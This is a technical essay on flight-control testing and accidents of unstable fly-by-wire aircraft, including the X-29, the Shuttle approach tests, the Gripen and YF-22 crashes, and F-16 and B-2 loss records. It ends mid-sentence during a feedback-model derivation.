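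The original calculations indicated that the twisting load on the canards would stay within its limit up to 6.4 g, the most the team allowed. In flight at Mach 0.95 and 10,000 feet, the load rose about twice as fast as predicted and reached the limit at about 4.5 g, so the team had to restrict manoeuvres in that part of the envelope.

The load calculations used early wind-tunnel results and treated the loads as proportional to angle of attack. More thorough tests in 1982, two years before the first flight, had shown that the relation was far from proportional. When Sims and colleagues put the 1982 data into the prediction program, the predicted load rose with g at a rate much closer to the correct one, although the predicted load at 1 g was now wrong. Engineers could therefore have found most of this error by calculation, without flight testing.

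The backup control system, which protected the aircraft from computer failures, also put unexpected loads on the canards. It held them at a different angle than the main system did, and in one comparison this multiplied their average load in level flight by about 2.5. Near Mach 0.95, the aircraft could pull no more than 3 g on the backup. The original structural analysis had not covered the backup system.

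At high angles of attack, turbulent air shook the inner wing flaps so hard that the load on them swung between almost zero and 120 percent of the limit. Engineers estimated from the flight data that the flap structure would last six hours under the worst shaking, or 1,440 manoeuvres of 15 seconds each. That was plenty for a research aircraft but probably too few for a fleet in service.

The team raised the loads in stages, extrapolating from each flight before allowing a harder manoeuvre. Sims and colleagues judged this conventional build-up adequate for safety. It worked even where the prediction was badly wrong, because the team measured the loads with strain gauges and could see a problem before the loads became dangerous.

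### Exploring high angles of attack

NASA used the second X-29 for flights at high angles of attack and fitted it with a parachute for recovering from spins. *Flight Test of the X-29A at High Angle of Attack* (Bauer, Clarke and Burken, 1995) reports that the team generally raised the angle of attack 5 degrees at a time. The team tried the most aggressive rolls at a given angle only after gentler tests had succeeded 10 degrees higher.

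Engineers had tested models in wind tunnels and dropped a 22 percent scale model from a helicopter. The results suggested that wing rock, an uncommanded rolling from side to side, would keep the programme from testing beyond an angle of attack of about 35 degrees. The predictions were too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others.

| Quantity | Prediction | Flight result |
|---|---|---|
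| Roll rate during wing rock near 40° | ±30° per second | ±14° per second |
| Highest usable angle of attack | 35° | Manoeuvres in all axes to 45° |
| Roll rate available near 30° | 10–15° per second | 40° per second |
| Nose-down control power | Nearly twice the recommended minimum | Slightly above the minimum |
| Angle at which the nose began to swing to one side | About 60° | About 43° |

If the team had trusted the wing-rock prediction, they would have given up too early. The error in nose-down control was more dangerous because that control brings the aircraft back from a high angle of attack, so the pilots checked nose-down control first at every new condition.

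Linear theory helped to explain the wing rock. The wind-tunnel tests had moved the ailerons by 10 degrees each way and assumed that smaller movements would have a proportional effect. In flight, the ailerons were weaker than predicted for movements under about 6 degrees and stronger for larger ones. At 30 degrees angle of attack, the oscillation was unstable in a linear model that used the weaker value and stable in one that used the stronger value. A small roll would therefore grow only until the ailerons were moving far enough to control it. Pilots didn't notice the wing rock while manoeuvring, when the ailerons were already moving a long way. More wind-tunnel runs with small aileron movements could have revealed the problem earlier.

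After the flights, engineers estimated the aerodynamic forces from the data, checked the new values against larger manoeuvres and updated the simulator. Before the next flight they varied those values to see how differently the aircraft might behave. Bauer and colleagues found that the simulator could not reliably predict exactly how the aircraft would handle, but its range of results always included the real response, which was enough to set limits for the next flight.

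The pilot could also choose between several gains in flight, as on the F-8. Because the wing rock was so mild, the team cut the suppression gain to about a quarter of the value that the model tests had suggested. Stronger roll commands then almost doubled the roll rate between 20 and 30 degrees at 200 knots.

Vortices from the nose caused another problem, unrelated to the quantities in the table. They shook the tail fin violently, with peak-to-peak accelerations of up to 110 g at its tip. The roll gyroscope picked up the vibration, and the control system passed the signal to the wing flaps as if the aircraft were rolling. During a full roll, the left outer flap's hydraulic system signalled a failure, and the same indication then appeared in half of the manoeuvres in that region. The gyroscope signal originally had no filters against structural vibration. Adding them and reducing the gain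 made the failures rare.

A fuller analysis could have included a path from the fin through the gyroscope to the flaps, but only if engineers had expected shaking that strong. Here the flights revealed an important connection missing from the model, rather than only measuring a quantity that theory had already identified.

### The X-31 and Tornado incidents

The X-31 used its thrust-vectoring paddles to fly at even higher angles of attack. Near 40 degrees, it rolled without pilot command, and engineers traced the motion to an aerodynamic asymmetry. At such angles, the air separates from the nose in vortices that can form unevenly although the nose looks symmetrical.

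In *High-Angle-of-Attack Yawing Moment Asymmetry of the X-31 Aircraft from Flight Test*, Brent Cobleigh (1994) found that the programme's two aircraft had different asymmetries despite their shared design. Some rolling manoeuvres drove the paddles and wing flaps to their limits. The team reduced the asymmetry by adding narrow strakes to the nose and blunting its tip, but strips fitted along the forebody to control the airflow increased it. Engineers had to measure each aircraft's asymmetry in flight because they could not have calculated the separate values from the same drawings.

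The Tornado incident had more to do with judgement. The aircraft went into a violent oscillation on the 42nd flight of its spin-prevention system, after the team had accepted milder warnings on earlier flights. Engineers on the AFTI/F-16 made a similar choice when they continued testing after single-channel failures, and the double failure followed on flight 44.

A mild oscillation is a poor guide to how bad the problem can get, because a slightly larger one may drive a control surface to its limit. The Tornado team already had enough warnings to tell, without another flight, that something was wrong. They needed to explain those warnings, as Gera's rule would have required on the X-29.

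### What simulation predicted about the F-16's deep stall

The F-16 can enter a deep stall, in which it descends steadily with its nose at a very high angle to the oncoming air. Even full nose-down control is then too weak to bring it out. The flight computer normally prevents deep stalls by limiting this angle, called the angle of attack, to about 25 degrees. Engineers therefore had to ask whether anything could carry the aircraft past that limit.

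NASA's Langley Research Center studied this in a two-cockpit simulator where pilots could fly against each other. Gilbert, Nguyen and Van Gunst (1976), in *Simulator Study of the Effectiveness of an Automatic Control System*, tested a lightweight fighter prototype with an angle-of-attack limiter. They found that the aircraft with its full control system was stable and manoeuvrable throughout its normal range, but concluded that it needed the limiter.

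*Simulator Study of Stall/Post-Stall Characteristics of a Fighter Airplane With Relaxed Longitudinal Static Stability* (Nguyen et al., 1979) used a simulation based on F-16 wind-tunnel data to describe how the protection could fail. In a fast, large roll at low speed, the aircraft's rotation could pitch the nose up faster than the controls could stop it. Pilots could also fly into a deep stall that was hard to leave. The study proposed control changes that made loss of control in rolls much less likely and gave pilots a reliable way to recover from the deep stall.

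F-16s also entered deep stalls in flight. The service aircraft has a switch that lets the pilot override the computer's limits and rock the nose up and down until it drops far enough for normal control to return.

The 1979 study was published in December, eleven months after the US Air Force received its first operational F-16s. By the end of that year, researchers had used simulation to identify the deep stall, a way into it and a way out. The publication dates do not show that the designers knew this when they settled the aircraft's shape and first control laws. The simulation also relied on low-speed tests of small models, so flight tests were still needed to establish whether the full-size aircraft behaved the same way.

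### Where the first step has to come from

Step-by-step testing works best when the danger increases gradually from a safe starting point. The X-56A, an unpiloted research aircraft with very flexible wings, had such a starting point. Its engineers were studying flutter, in which the air feeds energy into the bending and twisting of a wing. The vibration dies away below a certain speed but grows above it unless a control system suppresses it.

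Suppose the vibration decays at 0.4 per second at 100 knots, and this rate falls steadily to zero at 120 knots, the flutter speed. If the trend continues, the vibration at 122 knots grows at 0.04 per second and takes 17 seconds to double. Engineers can watch the damping fall as the speed rises, check the control system before the aircraft depends on it, and then fly just past the flutter speed, where the instability still grows slowly.

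NASA flew the X-56A past the speed at which it would have fluttered without active control. The aircraft had no pilot on board, which made the attempt easier to justify. Approaching flutter gradually did not remove every risk, and one of the aircraft crashed soon after take-off in November 2015, on its first flight with the flexible wings.

From its first take-off, the X-29 needed a control law to stop pitch disturbances that would otherwise double in half a second. Engineers therefore had to calculate a workable control law and test it on the ground with the real computers before flight measurements could improve it. Gera still listed the exact sequence of events at take-off and landing, when the control laws change, among the questions that simulation had not settled.

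Pilots could fly the F-8's airframe by hand, so its team could have used trial and error more freely. How far flight testing can replace theory therefore depends partly on how much time the pilot or ground crew has to recover from a mistake.

The X-59 has gone through the same sequence more recently. It made its first flight on 28 October 2025, from Palmdale to Edwards in California, at subsonic speed and with its landing gear down. NASA planned the 2026 flights to expand the envelope towards the aircraft's supersonic cruise at about Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet.

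The X-59's engineers can compare measured margins with the ones Grauer calculated, but the aircraft's long body makes the comparison harder. The X-29 team distrusted its sweep data from about 30 radians per second upward, because too little of the pilot's stick movement reached the control loop at those frequencies. A similar sweep on the X-59 would therefore give its poorest data near 33 radians per second, where the aircraft's structure starts to vibrate.

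## Crashes and near-crashes during development, and the redesigns that followed

Step-by-step flight testing gives little warning of a fault that appears only when a pilot moves the stick further or faster than on any earlier flight. The Space Shuttle, the Gripen and the YF-22 all had such faults, and their pilots encountered them close to the ground. The X-31 crashed because of a blocked air-data probe. The accidents destroyed four aircraft but killed nobody. In each case, somebody already had information that pointed to the danger.

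### The Space Shuttle's fifth landing test

In 1977 NASA tested how the Space Shuttle would land by releasing an unpowered prototype from the back of a Boeing 747. The pilots made the first four landings on a dry lake bed at Edwards, where they had plenty of room, and rated the pitch control about 2, close to the best possible. On the fifth flight, 26 October, Fred Haise and Gordon Fullerton tried to land at a chosen point on a concrete runway.

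As Haise moved the stick to control the rate of descent, the nose began to swing up and down. The elevons, the surfaces along the back of the wing, controlled both pitch and roll. When the elevons could move no faster, the computer gave priority to pitch, so some of the roll commands had no effect. The Shuttle touched down gently, bounced, and rolled from side to side for about four seconds. The rolling died away when Haise briefly stopped commanding roll, and the Shuttle then landed safely.

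Linear feedback theory accounts for the pitching well. Teper, DiMarco and colleagues (1981), in *Analyses of Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Conditions*, fitted a simple model to the Shuttle's response. In that model, if the pilot moves the stick back and forth at ω radians per second, the nose lags behind the stick by

lag = 90° + arctan(ω/3.5) + 57.3° × 0.264·ω.

The 90 degrees arise because the stick commands a rate of rotation, and the angle takes time to build up from it. The second term describes how slowly the rotation builds up, and the third is a pure delay of 0.264 seconds. The total lag reaches half a cycle at about 3.2 radians per second, or one swing every two seconds. The flight recordings show an oscillation at 3.4 radians per second. A pilot who pushed against the nose's movement at that pace would have reinforced the oscillation even with instant reactions, which is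 the situation Gibson's criteria are meant to prevent.

Haise also had trouble judging his flight path. To raise the nose, the elevons push the tail down, so the aircraft sinks slightly before it climbs. In most aircraft the cockpit is far enough forward to rise with the nose at once, but the Shuttle's is close to the point about which the aircraft rotates. Haise, quoted by the National Space Society, put the resulting delay in the pilot's perception of motion at about half a second. Teper and colleagues found a second, slower oscillation in the height recordings and pointed out that no feedback to the elevons can change how the flight path follows the aircraft's attitude, because that depends on the airframe and on where the pilot sits. Software could therefore make the nose respond better without removing this lag.

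Investigators disagreed about how much rate limiting contributed to the oscillation. In *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing* (1981), NASA's John Smith treated it as a significant factor alongside delay. Teper and colleagues concluded that it contributed little or nothing to the pitching. The recordings seem to support the second view. The software limited the elevons to 20 degrees a second, so in a two-second swing they could have travelled 20 degrees each way. They travelled about 15, so they were at full speed only part of the time. The limit mattered more in roll, because the pitching was already using most of the movement available to the elevons.

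John Smith's calculations also highlighted the stick's sensitivity, which grew with deflection. Moving the stick 10 degrees instead of 5 multiplied the command by about 2.8. Pilots could make fine corrections near the centre, but sustaining an oscillation took less effort as their corrections grew. Adding a 0.1-second delay cut that effort by at least another half.

It is less clear that theory had predicted the oscillation. John Smith wrote that earlier investigations had predicted it, and cited an analysis of the Shuttle by Ralph Smith, an engineer at Systems Research Laboratories. *A Theory for Longitudinal Short-Period Pilot Induced Oscillations* (Ralph Smith, 1977) had set out a general theory four months before the flight, but his analysis of the Shuttle is dated August 1979. Unless he had circulated the result before the flight, it explained the oscillation after it happened.

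Simulators and flights gave better warnings. Simulator studies run alongside the landing tests showed a tendency to oscillate. Recordings of the fourth flight, two weeks before the fifth, also show milder pitch oscillations just before touchdown. The good ratings came from landings in which the pilot did not have to touch down at a particular spot.

NASA changed the stick's sensitivity, made the computers sample their inputs more often, adjusted the pitch gains and revised the elevon limits. In June and July 1978, pilots flew the revised design in an in-flight simulator, where it still tended to oscillate when they tried to control the flight path tightly near touchdown. Five pilots also made 60 landings in NASA's fly-by-wire F-8.

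The eventual remedy included a filter that reduced the stick's sensitivity when the pilot began making large, rapid inputs. In *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*, Powers described the filter as a way to make an oscillation less severe, and credited changes in procedure with making the landing less difficult. The lag caused by the airframe and the cockpit's position remained.

### Rate limiting and the first Gripen crash

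The Gripen, a small Swedish fighter, is unstable at subsonic speeds and can go out of control within about a second if nothing corrects it. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype began to oscillate in pitch as its pilot came in to land in gusty wind. A wing struck the ground, and the crash destroyed the aircraft. The US Air Force test pilot Lionel Alford recounts in *How Compensation in Test and Evaluation Affects Aircraft Acquisition* (2004) that the first pilot to fly the Gripen had already found the controls too sensitive and reported oscillations in pitch and roll.

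A parliamentary commission later found that Sweden's defence procurement agency had also seen problems before the crash, according to *Positivt innehåll* (1994), an article in the Swedish Air Force's magazine FV-nytt. In four assessments, the agency wrote in increasingly sharp terms about serious shortcomings in the development of the control system. But each time it also judged that the aircraft would broadly meet its specification, and the government did not make the seriousness of the problem clear to parliament. Relations between the agency and the manufacturers were strained, and the agency struggled to get its concerns heard.

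The commission thought the manufacturers had underestimated the task. Foreign companies had introduced new technology over several types of aircraft, mastering each step before taking the next. Saab attempted an unstable airframe, a digital control system, a movable canard, a very small stick and difficult control laws in a single project. An American company that was designing the control system for Israel's similar Lavi fighter was supposed to design the Gripen's too, but its role shrank after the Lavi project ended, and Saab had to take over much of the work.

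According to *Flight Control Design – Best Practices*, the NATO task group's report, rate limiting (the limit on how fast the control surfaces can move) raised the effective delay in the Gripen's response from under 100 milliseconds to about 800.

Suppose the control law commands a surface to swing smoothly by A degrees either side of centre at ω radians per second. The fastest movement this requires is A·ω. Let R be the actuator's top speed and N = A·ω/R the ratio of the two. Once N exceeds about 1.9, the surface moves at full speed all the time, first one way and then the other. Each run lasts half a cycle, so the surface gets only

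π·R/(2ω)

degrees from the centre before it turns back. It turns back late, because it keeps chasing the command until the two meet, and by then the command has long since reversed. The delay between the command's peak and the surface's peak, as an angle, is

lag = arccos(π/(2N)),

and the useful part of the surface's movement shrinks to 4/(π·N) of what the control law asked for.

| Speed demanded, as a multiple of top speed | Added lag | Added delay in a two-second swing | Movement remaining |
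|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38° | 0.21 s | 64% |
| 3 | 58° | 0.32 s | 42% |
| 5 | 72° | 0.40 s | 25% |
| 10 | 81° | 0.45 s | 13% |

Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, give 45 degrees as the typical phase margin for an aircraft of this kind. Commanding the control surfaces to move at about 2.2 times their top speed causes enough lag to use up that margin. The surfaces also move less than commanded, which is dangerous because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback. At three times the top speed, the feedback is 7.5 decibels weaker, which is more than the customary gain margin allows.

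These figures fall short of 800 milliseconds. A single limited surface can add at most a quarter of a cycle, or half a second in a two-second swing. But the Gripen used the same surfaces for stabilisation and for the pilot's commands, so saturation also weakened the stabilising feedback, which could have slowed the aircraft's response further. The delay would also have been longer if the swing was slower.

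The change is abrupt for the pilot. The aircraft responds promptly to small stick movements but only after a long delay to large, quick ones, which pilots often make when they are already trying to correct something.

Saab revised the software and tested it in an American in-flight simulator, and flying resumed 15 months after the crash. The procurement agency then reported that the faults behind the crash had been fixed. The commission later said that some of the agency's statements from this period seemed to be based on misjudgements.

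### The crash over Stockholm

A second Gripen crashed during a display at a festival in central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation board (SHK), reconstructs the last seconds. The pilot, who had also survived the 1989 crash, was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 kilometres an hour. He briefly moved the stick fully right to level the wings while also pushing it forward. He commanded the opposite roll after the aircraft had rolled about 20 degrees, but it still went about 20 degrees past level.

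As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly and he pushed forward again. The aircraft began to weave in pitch and roll. After two swings he pulled the stick back, and the nose rose to a very steep angle at low speed. He ejected, and the Gripen fell on the island of Långholmen. About 15 people reported injuries, mostly slight, but one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns. The Independent's *Miraculous escape for spectators as military jet crashes during air show* (1993) put the crowd at almost half a million.

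The NATO report wrongly dates this crash to April 1990. SHK gives the date as 8 August 1993, and the Independent reported the crash that same evening. A second SHK report (1994) also places that year's festival between 6 and 15 August.

The low speed made saturation more likely. Earlier in the display the pilot had flown a turn at about 700 kilometres an hour, a speed at which one degree of surface movement produces about 5.4 times as much force as it does at 300. At the lower speed, the control law must move the surfaces much further to get the same effect, but the actuators are no faster.

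Alford writes that the manufacturer and the customer knew large stick movements could saturate the controls, but the pilot did not. According to an Associated Press story that Juhl (1993) reposted to an online discussion group, the inquiry's early view was that officials had known of the hazard but underestimated it. The NATO task group adds that engineers had already defined a fix, but flying continued without it.

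The pilot had flown about 50 displays in the Gripen without an accident, including at the 1992 Farnborough air show. That record was only enough to conclude that the chance of a crash was probably below about 6 percent per display, though it may have made the risk look small.

SHK attributed both crashes to shortcomings in the control system. Because the crashes were so similar, it also investigated how Saab checked new software and passed fault reports within the company.

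Saab eventually dealt with the rate limits by putting limiters in the software, so that the computer would not command the hydraulics to move faster than they could. An ordinary software limiter would cause the same lag as a slow actuator. Saab's version compensates for the lag, so the surface can reverse soon after the command does, without having to catch up with it first. The actuators are no faster, so a large command still produces less movement than the control law specifies.

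The procurement agency and Saab also brought in foreign specialists, and all the test pilots and test engineers took a course in the principles of the Gripen's control laws. The parliamentary commission still expected further adjustments during development and in service.

### The YF-22 crash and the F-22 redesign

The YF-22 accident, like the YF-16's unplanned flight, came from a control sensitivity that had seemed right in a simulator, but this time the aircraft was lost. On 25 April 1992, during a low pass over the runway at Edwards, the pilot selected afterburner and raised the landing gear, and the nose began to pitch up and down. The aircraft hit the runway on its belly, slid a long way and burned. The pilot escaped without serious injury.

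According to the NATO task group, engineers had raised the gains after pilots called the simulated aircraft sluggish, and calculated handling ratings were already poor in some flight regimes. Pilots' requests for more sensitivity in a simulator are unreliable, so the engineers should have looked harder at those ratings when they got this one.

The engineers had some reason to doubt the calculations. The YF-22 responded to the stick in an unconventional way, and the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) explains that existing criteria worked best for conventional responses. On designs like the YF-22, the criteria could be hard to reconcile with pilots' comments. The YF-22's manufacturers also suspected that one criterion, which Ralph Smith had helped develop, was too strict for their kind of control system. Boeing had found the same criterion probably too strict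 for the roll control of large transports.

The F-22 team changed the order of work by first setting analytical goals for the aircraft's response, then having pilots assess the design in simulator tasks hard enough to make them use the stick aggressively. It also chose a conventional response, partly to make calculated results easier to compare with pilots' opinions. Because the goals were fixed in advance, a complaint of sluggishness should no longer have been enough to justify a higher gain. The in-flight simulation before the first flight in 1997 added a check with real motion.

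The redesign may have left some regions of bad handling undiscovered. Alford raised the possibility that one of them caused a later loss of control in an F-22.

### The X-31's blocked probe

On 19 January 1995, an X-31 was returning to Edwards when ice blocked the probe that supplied its airspeed. The flight computers received a reading far below the true airspeed and raised the feedback gains to suit the lower speed. The X-31 began to oscillate and then pitched up out of control. The pilot ejected and survived with injuries.

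It does not take a very large error to cause this. Control laws commonly vary the gain in inverse proportion to dynamic pressure, as the Shuttle's did. If the true speed is V and the measured speed is V_m, the feedback is then too strong by a factor of

(V/V_m)².

An airspeed reading 29 percent too low doubles the strength of the feedback, which uses up a gain margin of 6 decibels. A reading of half the true airspeed quadruples the feedback.

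The X-31 originally had a heated probe, but the team had replaced it with an unheated type that worked better at high angles of attack. The pilot switched on the probe heating, unaware that the switch did nothing. All the flight computers used the same probe, so comparing their readings could not expose the error. NASA's investigators found that the manufacturer's safety analyses, which NASA had repeated, underestimated how severely a large pressure error would upset the control laws. The pilot could have selected a backup mode with fixed gains, but only if he had realised in time that the airspeed reading was wrong.

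No gap in control theory contributed to this crash. Engineers could have calculated the effect of a false airspeed, or tested it by feeding a falling pressure signal to the flight computers on a ground rig. A heated probe or an independent airspeed check would probably have prevented the accident.

### What the National Research Council concluded in 1997

After the Gripen and YF-22 crashes, an American committee reviewed unwanted oscillations between pilots and aircraft in military and civil flying. It used a classification that the control engineer Duane McRuer had proposed at a 1994 symposium (proceedings published as AGARD's *Active Control Technology*, 1995). In Category I, the pilot and the aircraft behave more or less linearly, and the oscillation comes from too much delay or sensitivity. In Category II, control surfaces also reach their limits of speed or travel. In Category III, the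 aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly, for example because the control system switches modes or a part fails.

If Teper and colleagues are right about the Shuttle, its pitching belongs in Category I. The Gripen's crashes fit Category II. In 1997 the National Research Council still found no reliable criteria for Categories II and III, and told designers to depend on thorough simulation and perhaps flight tests. It called the available criteria as a whole "tentative and incomplete".

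But the committee also found that in many cases simulation or analysis had already shown that an aircraft was susceptible, and those responsible had dismissed the signs too early. Sometimes time pressure or inexperience kept people from following up an odd test result. Some teams had chosen their criteria at the start and not revisited them as the design changed. Others had never properly divided the permissible delay among the subsystems, so each subsystem's delay could look acceptable even when the total was too long.

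The committee recommended assuming that a new aircraft is susceptible until tests show otherwise, and having several pilots search for the fault with demanding tasks. It rejected the argument that engineers may leave out a sequence of inputs because no pilot would ever make it.

Test pilots can also hide a fault without meaning to. Alford describes a case on the C-17, a military transport that rolled faster than pilots expected. Test pilots new to the aircraft generally complained, but they soon learned to compensate. When one of them reported the problem officially, the programme blamed the pilot. The manufacturer fixed the problem only after operational pilots reported it as a deficiency.

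Alford had a similar experience in a 1998 study of deliberately bad control systems, flown in a large simulator with a moving cab. He could not control some of them with the motion off but usually could with it on, and then had to force himself to let the oscillations continue. He flew the runs without motion first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also found that the simulator results did not match those from flight, where the worst designs had performed worse.

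### Whether the crashes taught anything new

The dates give some support to the view that these accidents taught engineers things that theory could not have told them. The US Air Force's main theoretical study of oscillations with rate limiting, *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995), began in October 1994, after both Gripen crashes and the YF-22 crash. Saab's paper on its compensated limiters came out in 1997. An AGARD workshop on the subject started from the premise that good design criteria existed but new aircraft kept oscillating, because powerful modern control systems introduced effects, such as rate limits, that the criteria did not handle.

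The opposite reading is that the crashes forced teams to use knowledge they already had. The best evidence for this is John Smith's work on the Shuttle. Eight years before the first Gripen crash, he calculated how rate limiting delays an aircraft's response, and found that at large stick inputs it added about 50 degrees of lag to the Shuttle's pitch rate. The formula behind the table for the Gripen needs only school trigonometry. Hendrik Mooij, who reviewed the 1994 symposium for AGARD, concluded from the number of handling problems that industry did not recognise the need to build handling specifications into the design process.

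The two readings conflict less than they seem to. By 1981 engineers could calculate the lag in a rate-limited aircraft, but in 1997 they still had no validated way to determine how much lag a pilot could tolerate. British Aerospace had been in a similar position with the Tornado's filters until Gibson worked out his limits from the oscillation.

The missing criteria also help explain why teams ignored warnings. Suppose that 20 designs in every 100 have a serious fault, and that a criterion flags 18 of them along with 32 of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, but a criterion that manufacturers considered too strict would behave something like this. Nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be false, and engineers who had seen several false warnings might well start ignoring them. That would still be a mistake, because a flagged design would have a 36 percent chance of a serious fault,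 against 4 percent for an unflagged one, and a few weeks of harder simulator tasks cost far less than an aircraft.

Hindsight exaggerates how clear the warnings were. Investigators search the records of aircraft that crashed but seldom those of aircraft that flew well, so nobody knows how many successful designs had equally worrying results. The National Research Council noted that manufacturers often treated such information as proprietary, which makes the comparison harder. It also found that no approach to the problem, whether based on formal criteria or experience, had consistently produced good or bad aircraft. Neglect of theory therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the teams that used formal criteria would then have done clearly better.

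The cases differ in how far they support each side. Stockholm is the clearest example of neglected knowledge, since the people in charge knew about the hazard and had a remedy. The X-31 comes close, but the knowledge was scattered and nobody had put it together. The YF-22's engineers had calculated results that looked bad, but they could not interpret them with confidence. The procurement agency's warnings before the first Gripen crash show that people knew the control system was in trouble, but not that anyone had calculated this particular failure. The Shuttle's pilots learned something about their task that the earlier, easier landings had not revealed, and they did so without losing the aircraft.

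Even without a validated criterion, a design team in the 1980s could have calculated which stick movements would saturate the actuators at each speed, and kept pilots away from those conditions until it had a fix. That would have meant fitting faster actuators, accepting a less agile aircraft or cancelling some displays.

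## What the service record shows

Aircraft in service accumulate far more flight hours than any test programme. The F-16 has the largest service record of any fighter with relaxed static stability. Dewitte (1999) put the worldwide fleet's total at eight million flight hours in December 1998, of which the US Air Force had flown 5.7 million.

### Loss rates of the F-16 and other military aircraft

The US Air Force lost 338 F-16s from 1975 to 2019, according to Air Force Safety Center data published in Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the fleet flew 200,000 to 300,000 hours a year after 1998, it had flown 10 to 12 million hours by 2019 and lost about three aircraft per 100,000 hours.

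The table compares this estimate with three smaller records. The F-35 row counts the October 2022 crash at Hill Air Force Base in Utah and seven earlier crashes listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Crashed Due to Computer Glitch Caused by Turbulence*. The fleet of B-2s, tailless bombers that depend on their computers for stability, had flown 75,000 hours at the time of its first crash, according to AVweb's *B-2 Crash Caused By Waterlogged Sensors*. The last column shows how far the true rate could plausibly differ from the observed rate, at 95 percent confidence.

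| Fleet | Losses | Flight hours | Losses per 100,000 hours | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force F-16s, 1975–2019 | 338 | about 11 million | 3.1 | 2.5–3.8 |
| F-16s of 18 other air forces, 1998 | 3 | 226,000 | 1.3 | 0.3–3.9 |
| All F-35s, to October 2022 | 8 | 600,000 | 1.3 | 0.6–2.6 |
| B-2s, to February 2008 | 1 | 75,000 | 1.3 | 0.03–7.4 |

The last three rates match only by coincidence. The B-2's rate is based on a single crash, and ending the count at the first loss tends to overstate the rate.

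The US F-16's record improved over time. The air force lost at least two F-16s every year from 1979 to 2013, none in fiscal 2014, and six, five, two, two and one in the next five years. Losses fell from about nine a year before 2014 to fewer than three a year over those six years, when 16 aircraft were lost. If the fleet flew 250,000 hours a year in those six years, the rate fell from about 3.4 to 1.1 losses per 100,000 hours.

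A single year's figure means little, because with an average of 2.7 losses a year, chance alone would produce a year with no losses about once in 14 years and a year with six or more about once in 18.

Counts of destroyed aircraft are also easier to compare over time than the "Class A" mishap rates that the US military usually publishes, because the damage threshold for Class A has risen from $1 million in Dewitte's 1999 report to $2.5 million now. Any mishap that kills someone or destroys an aircraft also counts as Class A.

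### Comparing the F-16 with stable fighters

The F-15 entered service with the same air force in the same decade, and its airframe is stable. The air force lost 126 F-15s from 1975 to 2019. It had bought roughly half as many F-15s as F-16s, so its losses per aircraft bought were about a third higher for the F-16.

Instability may not explain the difference in loss rates between the F-15 and the F-16. The F-15 has two engines and can usually fly home on one, but an F-16 pilot whose only engine fails must glide to a runway or eject. The two fleets also flew different missions. To isolate the effect of instability, analysts would have to compare only the losses that began with the flight controls.

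The older F-4 gives a rough comparison for loss of control. In a talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, a test pilot who had managed part of the F-16 programme recalled that F-4s had loss-of-control accidents about every two months. At high angles of attack, F-4 pilots had to keep the stick centred and roll with the rudder, because moving the stick sideways swung the nose the wrong way. The F-16's computer coordinates the control surfaces for the pilot and also limits the angle of attack. The speaker called the F-16's loss-of-control record excellent after 40 years, but gave no rate for either aircraft.

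The same talk gave the T-38 trainer, which has no fly-by-wire system, as an example of a safe design. The speaker said it would not go out of control, even though many pilots had tried to make it. Its small tail surfaces cannot push it to extreme angles, and its large fin keeps the nose pointing forward. So a fly-by-wire fighter can be safer than the F-4 without being safer than every stable aircraft.

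Service flying also exposed a gap in the F-16's protection. Flight tests had shown that at an angle of attack of about 29 degrees, the aircraft lost its natural tendency to keep its nose pointing into the airflow, so engineers set the limiter a few degrees lower. A squadron pilot carrying heavy stores under the wings then pulled up and rolled towards defending fighters, lost control and ejected. The stores had made the aircraft easier to upset. Engineers added a cockpit switch that applies lower limits for such loads. More tests with heavy stores at high angles of attack could have revealed the problem before the accident.

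### What brings F-16s down

The total of 338 covers every cause of loss, and individual investigations show how varied the causes are.

| F-16 accident | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Kansas, October 2014 | Two aircraft collided during combat practice |
| Central Command area, March 2016 | The engine lost power shortly after take-off |
| Near Washington, April 2017 | A misassembled engine control caused overspeed and fire |
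| New Mexico, April 2024 | The engine lost thrust 36 seconds after take-off |
| California Air National Guard aircraft | The pilot misapplied the recovery procedure after a stall |

Five accidents are too few to establish proportions, but they show why the total loss rate is a poor measure of flight control. Investigators did not identify the flight computers as the cause of any of them.

The causes can also overlap. The U.S. Air Force found that the impact in the Kansas collision tore off part of one aircraft's tail and its right flaperon (a control surface on the wing), and the pilot lost control. A database could list that accident under collision or loss of control. In the California case, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Error Caused F-16 Crash* reported that the board blamed complacency and other human factors, although the aircraft had first gone out of control.

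An engine failure in an unstable aircraft can become a control failure, because the engine also drives the generators and hydraulic pumps. The F-16 has an emergency power unit to keep the controls working. According to the U.S. Air Force, the pilot in the 2016 accident climbed before ejecting, so the controls evidently kept working for a time after the engine lost power.

A B-2 accident in December 2022 was unrelated to the bomber's stability. The landing gear had a hydraulic failure, and the left main gear collapsed as the aircraft landed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC releases accident report for December 2022 B-2A mishap*.

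### The B-2 whose sensors dried out

In three other service losses, the computers were working but acted on false information. The first was the crash of a B-2 on take-off from Guam on 23 February 2008. O'Connor and Lloyd (2009), in *The Unknown Known*, a NASA safety briefing, traced the sequence:

1. Moisture had entered three of the bomber's 24 air-pressure sensors. Before the flight, the system displayed a message asking for recalibration.
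2. Technicians recalibrated the sensors while they were wet, so the system stored a correction for the moisture.
3. The pilots switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required. The moisture evaporated, but the correction remained.
4. Airspeed then read 12 knots too high. Immediately after lift-off, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack and pitched the nose up to about 30 degrees.

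A B-2 bomber climbed only about 80 feet before it stalled, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*. Both pilots ejected, and the $1.4 billion aircraft was a total loss.

The airspeed error alone should have been tolerable. The magazine gives the true speed as 130 knots, so the computers were using about 142. If the B-2 adjusted its feedback to dynamic pressure in the usual way, the feedback would have been about 16 percent (1.5 decibels) too weak, which is well within the customary margin.

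The false angle of attack was more dangerous. The simple feedback model shows why. Suppose the sensor adds a constant error b to the true disturbance x. With growth rate p, gain k and no delay,
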